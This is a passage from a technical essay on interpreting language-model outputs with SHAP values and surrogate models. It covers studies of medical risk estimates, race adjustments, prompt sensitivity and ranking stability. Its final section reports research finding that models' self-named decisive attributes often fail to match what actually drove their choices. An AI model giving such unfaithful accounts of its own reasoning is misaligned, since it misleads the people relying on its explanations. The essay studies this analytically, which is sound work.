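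A low R² is a particular risk with forecasting questions, because a common list of features leaves out most of what they contain. Two election questions can have the same topic, horizon, length and wording, but one may concern a candidate who is far ahead and the other a candidate who is far behind. If the surrogate's R² is only 0.10, its SHAP values describe a small part of the differences between estimates. Reporting each feature's share of the total attribution hides this, since the shares add up to 100% however poor the fit is.

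### SHAP values of a linear surrogate

The rule from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's small example, coefficient times distance from the average, holds for any linear surrogate with independent features. Let the prediction be β₀ + Σβⱼxⱼ. When a feature is absent, its average replaces its value, so a coalition S has the prediction

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \bar x_j$$

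Adding feature i replaces its average with its actual value and leaves everything else unchanged. The effect is the same for every coalition, so the Shapley weights make no difference:

$$\phi_i = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \beta_i (x_i - \bar x_i)$$

If each extra day until the deadline raises the surrogate's prediction by 0.2 points and the average horizon is 100 days, a deadline 35 days away has a SHAP value of −13 points. Anyone with the coefficient and the average can work this out, so SHAP adds no new information here. SHAP values are still useful for presenting the results because they are all in points, so readers can directly compare features whose coefficients have different units, such as points per day and points per word.

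The mean absolute SHAP value is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. For a yes-or-no feature that is present in a share q of the questions, this is

$$2q(1-q)\,|\beta_i|$$

This value is largest when half of the questions have the feature and approaches zero when the feature is very rare or very common.

### A medical study with simulated patients

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, applied this method to invented patients. For their main experiment, they chose 20 risk factors for cardiovascular disease, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They gave each factor a probability distribution and drew values independently to generate 20,000 patients. Each prompt listed one patient's values and asked for only a number, the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years,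 so the results apply to a framing without a rationale.

GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each prompt ten times, at temperature 0. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear regression to the 200,000 answers. The table shows some of the coefficients as differences in risk, in percentage points. For measurements such as age, the difference is between the upper and lower quartiles in UK Biobank, a health study of several hundred thousand British adults.

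| Comparison | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or none | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease or none | +12.4 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
| Age 63 or 50 | +10.2 | +8.2 | +8.1 |
| Current smoker or non-smoker | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Systolic blood pressure 149.5 or 124.5 | +2.1 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Waist-hip ratio 0.93 or 0.80 | +0.06 | +0.51 | −0.04 |
| Uric acid 6.0 or 4.2 mg/dL | +0.06 | +0.10 | −0.08 |

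The models disagree about some important factors. Diabetes raises GPT-4's estimate by three times as many points as it raises Gemini's. Han and colleagues focus more on the last two rows, where the sign differs between models, and suggest that Gemini may have learned something incorrect about waist-hip ratio. Claude's coefficient for that ratio is 9.3 times GPT-4's, but the effect is only half a point even for Claude.

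The difference in sign for uric acid could also be chance. The reported confidence intervals are so narrow that the regression must have treated all 200,000 answers as independent. But the ten answers about each patient are not independent, because the equation's errors about that patient affect all of them. The true intervals could be up to about three times as wide, and then the uric acid intervals for GPT-4 and Gemini would both include zero.

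The regressions explained between 68.3% and 87.6% of the variation in the answers. That is a good fit for such simple equations, probably helped by prompts that contained almost nothing except the coded features. Individual predictions can still be far off. The reported intervals imply a typical error of about 5 percentage points for Claude, 6 for GPT-4 and 7 for Gemini. The one prompt printed in the paper describes a 64-year-old woman with abnormal blood fats and a family history of heart disease, and the answer given is 9.5%. For her, GPT-4's equation predicts 20%, Claude's 16% and Gemini's 12%. For a healthy 40-year-old woman with ordinary test results, GPT-4's equation predicts a risk of about −12%. Fitting the log-odds would at least keep predictions between 0% and 100%.

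Han and colleagues then computed SHAP values for the equations to show how much each factor contributed to one patient's predicted risk. They say the language model itself cannot provide this insight, but Nan and colleagues used direct attribution to get such values from a language model for stroke risk.

The surrogates' outputs were also smoother than the language models' answers, which tended to cluster around particular values. The researchers consider this smoothness an advantage, and it may well be one for predicting disease. But a surrogate that removes the clustering leaves part of the language model's behaviour unexplained.

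### Predicting disease and matching the model

To evaluate the surrogates, Han and colleagues used the records of 357,113 people in UK Biobank, of whom 6.4% had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. They measured the C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk had the event sooner. The surrogates for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini scored 0.736, 0.740 and 0.732. All three scored 0.005 to 0.020 higher than two established risk calculators.

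The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. The average predicted risk was 13.7% for GPT-4's surrogate, 11.8% for Claude's and 7.9% for Gemini's, all above the actual 6.4%. In a similar experiment on strokes, the surrogates had about the same C-index as an existing calculator.

Han and colleagues argue that poor predictions would have indicated that the approximation had failed. That seems mistaken, because the test compares the surrogates with what happened to people, not with the language models' answers. If a language model is wrong about a risk factor, a faithful surrogate should reproduce the mistake and predict disease less well. A surrogate could also predict disease better than the language model does by averaging out erratic answers. The R² is better evidence that these surrogates match the language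 models.

### Race in estimates of kidney function

The study's clearest result concerns kidney function. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, a practice that medical societies have since rejected. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether language models still make this adjustment.

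They generated 20,000 patients with an age, a sex, a creatinine level and a race (Black or White), and asked each model once about each patient. They then fitted the logarithm of the answers, so that each effect became a multiplier. For Black patients the multiplier was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. GPT-4's estimates were about 15% higher for Black patients than for White patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, and Claude's adjustment was larger than the rejected equation's. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay treatment.

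This evidence is strong because the researchers assigned race independently of everything else, so the difference can't come from the Black patients being older or having different creatinine levels. SHAP values add little here. With equal numbers of Black and White patients, GPT-4's multiplier becomes a SHAP value of +0.071 on the log scale for every Black patient and −0.071 for every White patient, which is harder to understand than "15% higher".

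A single coefficient can hide an effect that differs between groups. In an experiment on lung capacity, researchers fitted separate equations for men and women and found that GPT-4's estimates were 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for White men, but 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for White women. One equation with a single race coefficient would have shown a reduction of about 0.09 litres for Black men and women alike.

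### The same surrogate in a different population

Han and colleagues gave every category an equal share of the simulated patients, reasoning correctly that the proportions should not affect regression coefficients. But the proportions do affect a SHAP ranking. The table shows the formula for yes-or-no features applied to GPT-4's coefficients for cardiovascular risk, first with the balanced simulated patients and then with the proportions in UK Biobank.

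| Factor | Coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP, simulated | Share of people in UK Biobank | Mean absolute SHAP, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 7.3 | 4.5% | 1.3 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.4 | 6.2 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| Blood pressure treatment | 9.0 | 4.5 | 18.4% | 2.7 |
| Male sex | 6.2 | 3.1 | 44.7% | 3.1 |
| Family history | 2.9 | 1.5 | 42.0% | 1.4 |

Male sex moves from fourth place to first, and chronic kidney disease drops from second to last, although the equation is the same. Both rankings are correct. The balanced one shows how strongly the predictions respond to each factor, while the UK Biobank one shows how much each factor contributes to the differences among those people.

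A ranking over an unbalanced dataset can therefore hide a serious bias. If only 2% of patients were Black, the mean absolute SHAP value of race in GPT-4's kidney estimates would fall from 0.071 to 0.006, and race could easily rank near the bottom, even though each Black patient would still get an estimate 15% higher than a similar White patient's. For the same reason, an analyst who ranks the features of forecasting questions should report how common each feature is, along with its coefficient or average effect.

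### Features that occur together

Features are rarely independent in real question sets. Suppose an analyst has 500 questions about sport and 500 about politics, and 90% of the sports questions close within a week, compared with 10% of the political ones. The language model ignores the topic and gives an average estimate of 60% to questions that close within a week and 30% to the others. Its average estimate is then 57% for sport and 33% for politics. A surrogate that includes topic but not time to close would show a 24-point effect of topic, all of which comes from time to close.

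Including both features solves the problem in this simple case but makes the estimates less precise. Because topic and horizon are strongly correlated, the standard error of each coefficient is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were independent. Boosted trees can also divide the credit between them differently from a regression. Many implementations randomly leave some features out of each tree, so a tree that can't use the horizon may use the topic instead.

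Topic and horizon can also correlate with how often the events happen. If most political questions in a set are about dramatic changes that rarely occur, a model might give them low estimates because of their topic, their wording or the information it has about each case. The average estimates would look the same under all three explanations, and a surrogate can't distinguish them if its features leave out that information.

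Simulated cases avoid this confounding because the analyst controls how the features vary. Han and colleagues add that a model may have seen real cases during training and could answer them from memory. But sampling features independently can produce strange combinations, such as a patient "without diabetes" whose blood sugar is far into the diabetic range. A forecasting question built entirely from random features would probably be even stranger.

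A sensible compromise is to take real questions and randomise the features that can be changed. An analyst could randomly assign each of 200 questions a near or distant deadline, and separately randomise whether it includes a base rate. Apart from chance, these two features would then be independent of the topic and of each other, so the analyst could interpret their coefficients as effects on the language model's estimates. The results for topic would remain descriptive, because changing a question's topic from football to a parliament, for example, would change other features too.

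### Prompt length as a leading feature

*PHRBENCH* (2026) shows how hard interpreting a ranking of observed features can be. Its prompts combine a science or coding question with a false statement, such as a claim that the human body can't make any vitamins. To predict which prompts lead language models to correct the false statement and still reach the right answer, the researchers coded 24 features of each prompt. Fixed rules produced 15, such as length and the number of negations, and GPT-4o scored the other nine, such as how clearly the statement breaks a rule of the subject.

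They fitted boosted trees to 2,587 prompts and tested them on 647 others, keeping all versions of the same question on one side of the split. The AUROC was 0.847, so the surrogate was fairly good at ranking prompts by their chance of success. Its accuracy was 86.3%, but always predicting failure would score about 79%, because the reported precision and recall imply that about a fifth of the test prompts were successes. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.531, but the reported precision and recall imply 0.61, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

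Total prompt length ranked first, with 20.75% of the total attribution. The length of the candidate answers had 8.78%, the length of the question 8.76%, and the degree to which the false statement breaks a rule of the subject 7.40%. Total prompt length is the sum of three other features: the lengths of the question, the false statement and the candidate answers. The four length features together have 41.7% of the attribution, but how it is divided among them depends on which features the researchers chose to include, so the 20.75% means little by itself.

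*PHRBENCH* takes the weak interactions between features as a sign that they capture largely complementary information. This doesn't follow, because features can overlap in the data without interacting in the surrogate, as when two copies of the same column split the SHAP attribution between them.

Prompt length may also be a proxy for something else. For example, it partly reflects question format, because open-ended questions have no candidate answers to list. The paper rightly warns that its SHAP values describe the fitted model and are not causal effects. To test whether length itself matters, the researchers could add irrelevant sentences to randomly chosen prompts and compare the success rates.

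### Estimates, errors and agreement with people

The surrogate in *PHRBENCH* predicts success rather than a probability estimate. In forecasting, a surrogate can predict the estimate itself, the estimate's error against the outcome, or its agreement with human judgement. A feature that ranks first for one of these targets can rank last for another.

Suppose events with a near deadline happen 20% of the time and events with a distant one 60% of the time. When the question gives a base rate, the model's estimates are exactly right. Without one, they are 20 points too high on half of the questions and 20 points too low on the other half. If the four types of question are equally common, the results are:

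| Type of question | Average estimate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Near deadline, base rate given | 20% | 0.16 |
| Near deadline, no base rate | 20% | 0.20 |
| Distant deadline, base rate given | 60% | 0.24 |
| Distant deadline, no base rate | 60% | 0.28 |
| **Mean absolute SHAP of the deadline** | **20 points** | **0.04** |
| **Mean absolute SHAP of the base rate** | **0 points** | **0.02** |

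A base rate makes the estimates more accurate without changing their average. The deadline ranks first for both targets, the estimate and the Brier score, although the model handles deadlines perfectly. The deadline affects the Brier score because an event with a 60% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance, even for an ideal forecaster. To find the model's weaknesses, an analyst could subtract the score of a good comparison forecast, such as a market price, from the model's score before fitting the surrogate.

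A feature can also affect the model's estimates without affecting how closely they agree with human forecasts. If a near deadline lowers the model's estimates and human forecasts by the same 20 points, the gap between them stays the same, so none of the disagreement is attributed to the deadline.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) studies agreement of this kind in marking student essays. It compares 15 open models, under 523 prompt configurations, with human raters of 631 German-language responses in economics and medicine, partly to find which prompt and model features most influence performance. When the best configuration replaced one human rater, the raters' agreement stayed the same or improved on 91 of 103 criteria. Ranking features for this target would show which prompts produce marks like the human raters', but not which marks are correct,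 because human raters can share a bias.

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, use SHAP to explain which of two rationales people prefer. They took mathematical and logical questions from two collections of human preferences, 1,367 from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench. Three language models scored the rationales on 12 attributes, such as correctness and conciseness, and the paper's three lead authors scored a random sample. The researchers then fitted boosted trees to predict the preferences from each set of scores. The attribute with the most influence depended on who had done the scoring:

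| Source of the scores | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correctness | Completeness |
| OLMo 2 32B | Correctness | Completeness |
| Human annotators | Completeness | Correctness |

Correctness is among the top five in all eight rankings, so its importance seems fairly secure, but the exact order of the features is not. On MT-Bench, conciseness counts in a rationale's favour with Gemini's scores but against it with GPT-4o's. Some of the difference between the human and the model rankings could come from the smaller human sample. But the rankings based on the three language models also differ, even though they explain the same preferences.

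The same could happen with forecasting questions if a language model codes features that require judgement, such as topic or the direction of the wording. To check this, an analyst can have a second model or a person code the questions independently, refit the surrogate on the new codes, and compare the two rankings.

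## Testing whether the ranking holds over repeats and prompts

Two runs of the same SHAP analysis rarely give identical values. A language model's answers vary from call to call, and an analysis that samples coalitions may draw different ones each time. A new wording or a new rationale framing can change the values too. Extra calls reduce the noise in the answers, but they don't remove the effect of the prompt. If several of these things change at once, the analyst can't tell which one moved the ranking, so each test should change only one:

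| Source of variation | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | The answers | Prompts and coalitions |
| Sampled coalitions | The random orders of the features | Prompts and stored answers |
| Equivalent wordings | The words of the prompt | Facts, framing and coalitions |
| Rationale framing | How the prompt requests or supplies reasons | Facts, other wording and coalitions |

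Changing the wording or framing means collecting new answers from the model, so the results of those two tests also include variation between calls. The repeated-call test shows how much of the change that variation alone could explain.

### The noise in one attribution

Suppose two answers to the same prompt differ by 9 points on average, which is close to what Jhang measured for Qwen3-8B. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the average difference between two answers is

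$$E|p_1 - p_2| = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

so σ is about 8 points. A feature's marginal effect is also a difference between two answers, so its noise has a standard deviation of 8√2, or about 11 points. Averaging over K independent pairs of answers gives the attribution a standard error of

$$SE = 8\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

The standard error is 3.6 points for K = 10 pairs and 1.1 points for K = 100. For GPT-6.1 Sol, whose answers differed by only 2.3 points, σ is about 2, so the standard error is only 0.9 points at K = 10.

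A ranking depends on the gaps between feature attributions, which are noisier than the attributions themselves. If two attributions have independent errors, the standard error of their gap is 5.1 points with ten pairs each, so the gap must be about 10 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero. With 100 pairs each, a gap of about 3 points is enough.

Sampling coalitions also adds error. If a feature's true effect varies across random orders with standard deviation τ, the standard error over K orders becomes √((τ² + 2σ²)/K). With τ = 8, the standard error is 4.4 points for ten orders and 1.4 for a hundred.

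These formulas assume that the analyst makes new calls for every pair. Naudot and colleagues store one answer per coalition to restore efficiency, which breaks that assumption because the analyst reuses the same error whenever a coalition recurs. With ten features and σ = 8, this leaves about 1.7 points of noise in each attribution, however many orders the analyst samples.

Forecasts can look reliable over a dataset and still be too noisy for SHAP. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses. That is a good reason to trust the average forecast, but a SHAP value depends on differences between versions of one question. If probability estimates had an overall standard deviation of 25 points, the remaining 4% of the variance would give a standard deviation of 5 points per answer and about 7 points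 per marginal effect, which is the difference between two answers.

The percentage also depends on how varied the inputs are. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents repeatedly analysed the same simulated samples. When the comparison was limited to samples generated under the same conditions, variation between runs on one sample made up 26% to 46% of the variance in a single decision for three current models.

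### Thirty runs on company filings

Chen and Guo repeated a full Shapley analysis 30 times. GPT-5.2 read the risk section of a company's annual report and rated the company's risk from 0 to 10, and the features were the blocks of text under each heading. For every heading, they report the average distance between its rank in one run and its rank by average value. The five largest values for the bank Wells Fargo were:

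| Heading | Mean value | 95% interval | Average distance in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, markets and liquidity | 2.32 | 2.23 to 2.40 | 0.50 |
| Credit | 2.16 | 2.11 to 2.21 | 0.53 |
| Regulation | 2.11 | 2.05 to 2.18 | 0.77 |
| Operations, strategy and law | 1.59 | 1.54 to 1.63 | 0.00 |
| Mortgage business | 1.16 | 1.11 to 1.20 | 0.00 |

The top heading's interval lies above the others, so its lead on average is fairly secure. But the intervals are for the mean of 30 runs, and single runs vary about 5.5 times as much. Since only the top three headings trade places, a distance of 0.50 means that the top heading lost first place in 25% to 50% of the runs. Chen and Guo find such swaps acceptable when the values are close. That seems right for a risk manager who will read all three sections anyway, but not for a researcher who names the most important feature after a single run.

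The sign of a SHAP value can be as unstable as its rank. For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo used the 2020 filing as the baseline for the 2021 one. The section on product risks had a value of +0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. If values are roughly normally distributed across runs, about a third of the runs would have produced a negative value for that section.

Forecasts will probably be noisier than the study's two bank ratings. Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank both averaged 10.0, the top of the scale. The attributions sum to 10, so the empty text must have scored about zero. The scores for the full and empty texts have a large weight in the Shapley formula, and in this study they hardly varied.

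### Testing the coalitions and the surrogate

To test coalition sampling with the fewest model calls, the analyst can use a few questions with eight features or fewer, query the model once for every coalition (at most 256 per question), and store the answers. The analyst then computes the attributions from many different samples of feature orders. This takes no new calls, and any spread in the results comes from the sampling. Comparing each sample's attributions with the exact values, computed from all the coalitions, also shows how many orders the full study needs.

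*MaxShapley* (2025) introduces a method for dividing credit for an AI search engine's answer among its sources. On two datasets, KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens as this method to match the full Shapley ranking equally well. A sample size that works for one method may therefore be far too small for another.

With a surrogate, the questions are the main sample. The analyst can resample them with replacement, refit the surrogate and recompute the ranking, repeating the process a few hundred times. Each draw should keep all the answers to a question together, since they are no more independent than the ten answers about each simulated patient. According to *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a paper on tests of code-writing models, treating R answers per question as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between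 answers to the same question. With five answers and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 4.6, so the correct intervals are about twice as wide.

Refitting often makes correlated features swap places in the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features, such as topic and time to close, keep swapping, reporting them as tied or as one group is more honest than using the order from the last fit.

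### Comparing two rankings

The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. Suppose five features rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one analysis and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in another. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. Many readers would call that strong agreement, yet the most important feature has changed. Two random orders of five features reach 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries.

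| Measure | Result here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | A change of leader |
| Overlap of the top three | 3 of 3 | The order within the top three |
| Same leader | No | Everything below first place |

None of these measures detects a sign change if the ranking uses absolute values. Small values often change sign by chance, so an analyst should count the sign changes but give weight only to those where both intervals exclude zero.

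*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP values with language models' own choices of important sentences in 1,230 classroom transcripts. It reports Spearman correlations and the Jaccard similarity of the two top-ten lists (the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one). However, it averages the absolute SHAP values over several runs before ranking, and noise inflates such an average. With a standard error of 3.6 points, a feature with no effect would get a mean absolute value of about 2.9. Averaging the signed values over runs before taking absolute values mostly avoids this inflation.

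*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the attributions for a model's answer with those for its written explanation. The Spearman correlations were consistently higher than the cosine similarities, which also reflect the relative sizes and signs of the values. The paper concludes that models preserve rankings better than sizes. That is plausible, but the two measures work on different scales, so the higher Spearman correlations are weak evidence for it.

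For each of the four sources of variation, a report should give:

- a 95% interval for every attribution, with the number of calls, orders and questions behind it
- the Spearman correlation between the rankings
- the overlap of the top three features, and whether the leader changed
- the number of sign changes, and how many of them are larger than the noise.

### Prompts with the same meaning

Testing whether a ranking holds across equivalent wordings requires prompts that are equivalent. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Separate checks tested whether each rewrite kept the meaning and task constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording enough to count as a real change, and 262 prompts passed. The intervals came from resampling 34 families of related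 prompts rather than single prompts. For forecasting questions, the checks should also cover the deadline and the settlement rules, since "by December" and "in December" can describe different events.

The similarity between two wordings also needs a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a good example, although it studies circuits (sets of connections inside a model) rather than SHAP values. In one comparison, the circuits for two wordings of an instruction overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65% to 70% for two halves of the same data and less than 5% for random circuits. The rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than a new sample of data would. Similarly, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 between two wordings is not evidence of a wording effect if two runs with one wording also give 0.8, but it shows a real effect if repeats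 reliably give 0.98.

Few studies test Shapley attributions under paraphrase, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover probability forecasts. The closest is *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, by Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026). They computed SHAP values for the words of film reviews in three small sentiment classifiers, then replaced about 20% of the words with dictionary synonyms. Their stability score fell by 10% to 14% for BERT and by 9% to 10% for RoBERTa. It fell by 13% to 23% for the third model, DistilBERT, from values already close to zero, although they describe that model as more robust.

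The score is poorly suited to this question because it averages the cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different reviews with the same label, and never compares a review with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews can praise a film for different reasons, in which case even a perfectly stable method would score low. Features that are whole facts allow a more direct test, because the SHAP value of a fact such as the deadline can be compared across two wordings.

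*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) compares attributions before and after paraphrase, though not with Shapley values. It identifies which of a user's messages led a model to give an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing those messages lowered the F1 score for finding the right ones from 61.9 to 46.9, while the rate of false attributions in harmless conversations barely changed. This suggests that attributions can be sensitive to wording even when the meaning stays the same, but it is weak evidence of how sensitive SHAP values for forecasts would be.

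If a language model codes the features for a surrogate, the wording of the coding prompt also needs testing. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three rewordings of the prompt, 84% to 89% of the labels matched the originals.

### How much prompt and scoring choices can explain

The same tools can show which of the analyst's choices matter most. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) did this for rankings of models instead of features. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt template, the decoding randomness, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the scoring method, which either read the answer from the generated text or compared the probabilities of the fixed options. For each pair of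 models, they counted how many configurations reversed the order found in most configurations.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Largest share reversing the verdict | Orders of the three models that occurred (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any order by choosing the configuration. On TruthfulQA, the order depended heavily on the scoring method, and all 12 configurations that compared option probabilities gave the same order.

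To find out which choices were responsible, Li, Fan and Zhuang fitted boosted trees that predict the scores and the winner of each pair from the configuration, then computed SHAP values for the template, decoding, number of examples and scoring method. In a separate analysis of variance, limited to answers read from generated text, no single choice dominated on any benchmark. Interactions, including those between models and choices, accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation. With interactions that large, a ranking of the choices by mean absolute SHAP value is hard to interpret, because the value for "template" can't show whether the template matters everywhere or only for one model.

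These are small models from 2024, and the spread of scores seems to depend on model size. In a narrower test of two of the model families at about 32 to 34 billion parameters, the spread almost disappeared on ToxiGen and XSTest but remained large on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. They used a regression to predict the logit of the correct answer, which is the raw score a model gives a token before converting all the scores to probabilities. The template explained more of the variation than the question did in nine of eleven models. The exceptions were the two smaller versions of GPT-2.

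Variation in logits does not establish that a forecast depends more on the template than on the event. If a template adds 3 to the logits of all tokens, no probability changes, but the variation in logits is still attributed to the template. The models also had at most 4 billion parameters. For a SHAP ranking, the more relevant quantity is the variation that neither the template nor the question explains alone. A logit has essentially no random noise when the prompt is fixed, so this remainder is the interaction between the two, meaning that a template changes the logits more for some questions than for others.

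### Framing as a feature

An analyst can enter rationale framing in the Shapley calculation as one more feature, with the original prompt as its baseline. In the example of the opposition leader, the other prompt asks for the strongest reasons against the event before the estimate. There are now three features and eight coalitions, and the tables for the two prompts already contain all eight estimates:

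| Analysis | Poll lead | Deadline | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +35 | −15 | |
| Reasons against first | +17.5 | −22.5 | |
| Average of the two | +26.25 | −18.75 | |
| Framing as a third feature | +25 | −20 | −15 |

The values in the last row sum to −10 points, the change from 40% for the stripped question under the original prompt to 30% for the full question under the other prompt. The −15 shows that the framing matters, but not that it changes the ranking. The poll lead ranks first in both of the last two rows, although the deadline ranks first when the prompt asks for reasons against the event.

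The missing information is the interaction between the framing and each question feature. Its Shapley version is simply the difference between the feature's values under the two framings:

$$I_i = \phi_i^{B} - \phi_i^{A}$$

This is −17.5 points for the poll lead and −7.5 for the deadline. Averaging the two sets of attributions hides it, because the averaged attributions explain only the average of the two estimates.

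There is still good reason to average over paraphrases. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) argues that a single prompt is brittle and cites evidence that averaging over several wordings gives more stable scores. This works well for differences the analyst isn't studying, such as "probability" versus "chance". But the analyst does want to study the differences between framings, so each framing needs its own attributions. Each framing should also appear in several wordings, because an apparent effect of framing may otherwise come only from the particular sentences used.

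Testing an interaction takes more data than testing a single attribution. With σ = 8 and K independent pairs of answers under each framing, the interaction's standard error is 16/√K, or 5.1 points for ten pairs and 1.6 for a hundred. With ten pairs, the poll lead's interaction of −17.5 would be distinguishable from zero, but the deadline's −7.5 would have a 95% interval from about −17 to +2.

Over many questions, the δ terms in the surrogate regression estimate the same kind of interaction. Every question should be asked under every framing (a crossed design), as Jhang did with the "learned" and "someone said" wordings. If each framing had its own questions, a difference between the questions could be mistaken for an interaction. The intervals should again come from resampling whole questions. Ten features give ten interactions to test. If none is real, independent tests at the 5% level would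 still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time, so the analyst should correct for the number of tests.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the ranking is stable. An interval from −17 to +2 points includes zero, but also changes large enough to move the deadline from last place to first.

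## What the attributions show about the model's reasoning

A SHAP value can stay the same over repeats, rewordings and framings and still be misread. In the original example of the opposition leader, the poll lead is worth +35 points. A reader could take this to mean any of three things:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this input changes the output | Adding the poll report raises the estimate | Queries with and without the report |
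| The model used this consideration | The model took being ahead as a reason to expect victory | Queries that vary what the report says |
| This internal computation produced the number | A part of the network that represents "ahead" raised the estimate | Experiments inside the network |

Direct attribution supports the first claim well because it averages exactly these comparisons. If the noise is small, the poll report raises the estimate on average over the orders, relative to the chosen baseline.

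Testing the second claim takes further queries. Deleting the report removes both the news that her party leads and the fact that anyone has polled the race. Suppose the model's estimate is 40% with no report, 70% if the report says the party leads and 65% if it says the party trails. Then 25 of the 30 points come from the mention of a poll, and only 5 from the lead. An analyst would find this by replacing "leads" with "trails", but not by only deleting the report.

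SHAP values can't establish the third claim because they depend only on the answers to the coalitions. A language model and a table of four stored numbers would have the same SHAP values if they returned the same answers.

Surrogate attribution supports even the first claim only if the surrogate fits the model's estimates well and the analyst varied the feature independently of everything else, as Han and colleagues did with race. Otherwise, it shows only which kinds of question get high estimates, not why they get them.

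### The attribute a model names as decisive

When a model explains its own answer, it usually makes a claim of the second kind. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compare such statements with a surrogate fitted to the model's choices. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each drug, for example, had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each choice involved a trade-off between attributes. The model gave its choice and named one attribute as the most important.

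For each model setting and theme, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 pairs of options and tested it on 100 others:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here d_f is option A's lead over option B on attribute f, from −2 to 2 levels. An attribute's contribution is β_f d_f, and the decisive attribute is the one that contributes most to the option the surrogate predicts. These contributions are the surrogate's SHAP values in log-odds, because every pair also appears with the labels A and B swapped, so the average of each d_f is zero. Freedman and Toni don't mention SHAP.

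The surrogate predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the test pairs. A rule that gave all attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, so the models were weighting the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named matched the surrogate's decisive attribute in only 61.0% of responses.

Two control versions of the drug problems replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the packaging's symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of responses, and it was the surrogate's decisive attribute in at most 1.6%, so neither the stated reasons nor the choices were arbitrary.

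The difference between 80.4% and 61.0% is hard to interpret because the surrogate sometimes predicts the wrong option. Its decisive attribute then favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names an attribute in favour of its own choice can't match it. If models always name an attribute that favours their choice, the highest possible agreement is 80.4%, and the named attribute matched in 76% of the cases where a match was possible.

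However, if Freedman and Toni drew the ratings evenly, a model that named a random attribute from those favouring its choice would match the surrogate nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 76% observed. This baseline is high because only one attribute favours the chosen option in roughly four pairs out of ten. On average, then, the stated reasons carried little information beyond which attributes favoured the choice.

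The rates also varied widely around the average. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the surrogate's decisive attribute in 85.2% of its policy responses, while GPT-5-nano without it did so in 36.8% of its software responses.

### Whether the surrogate is at fault

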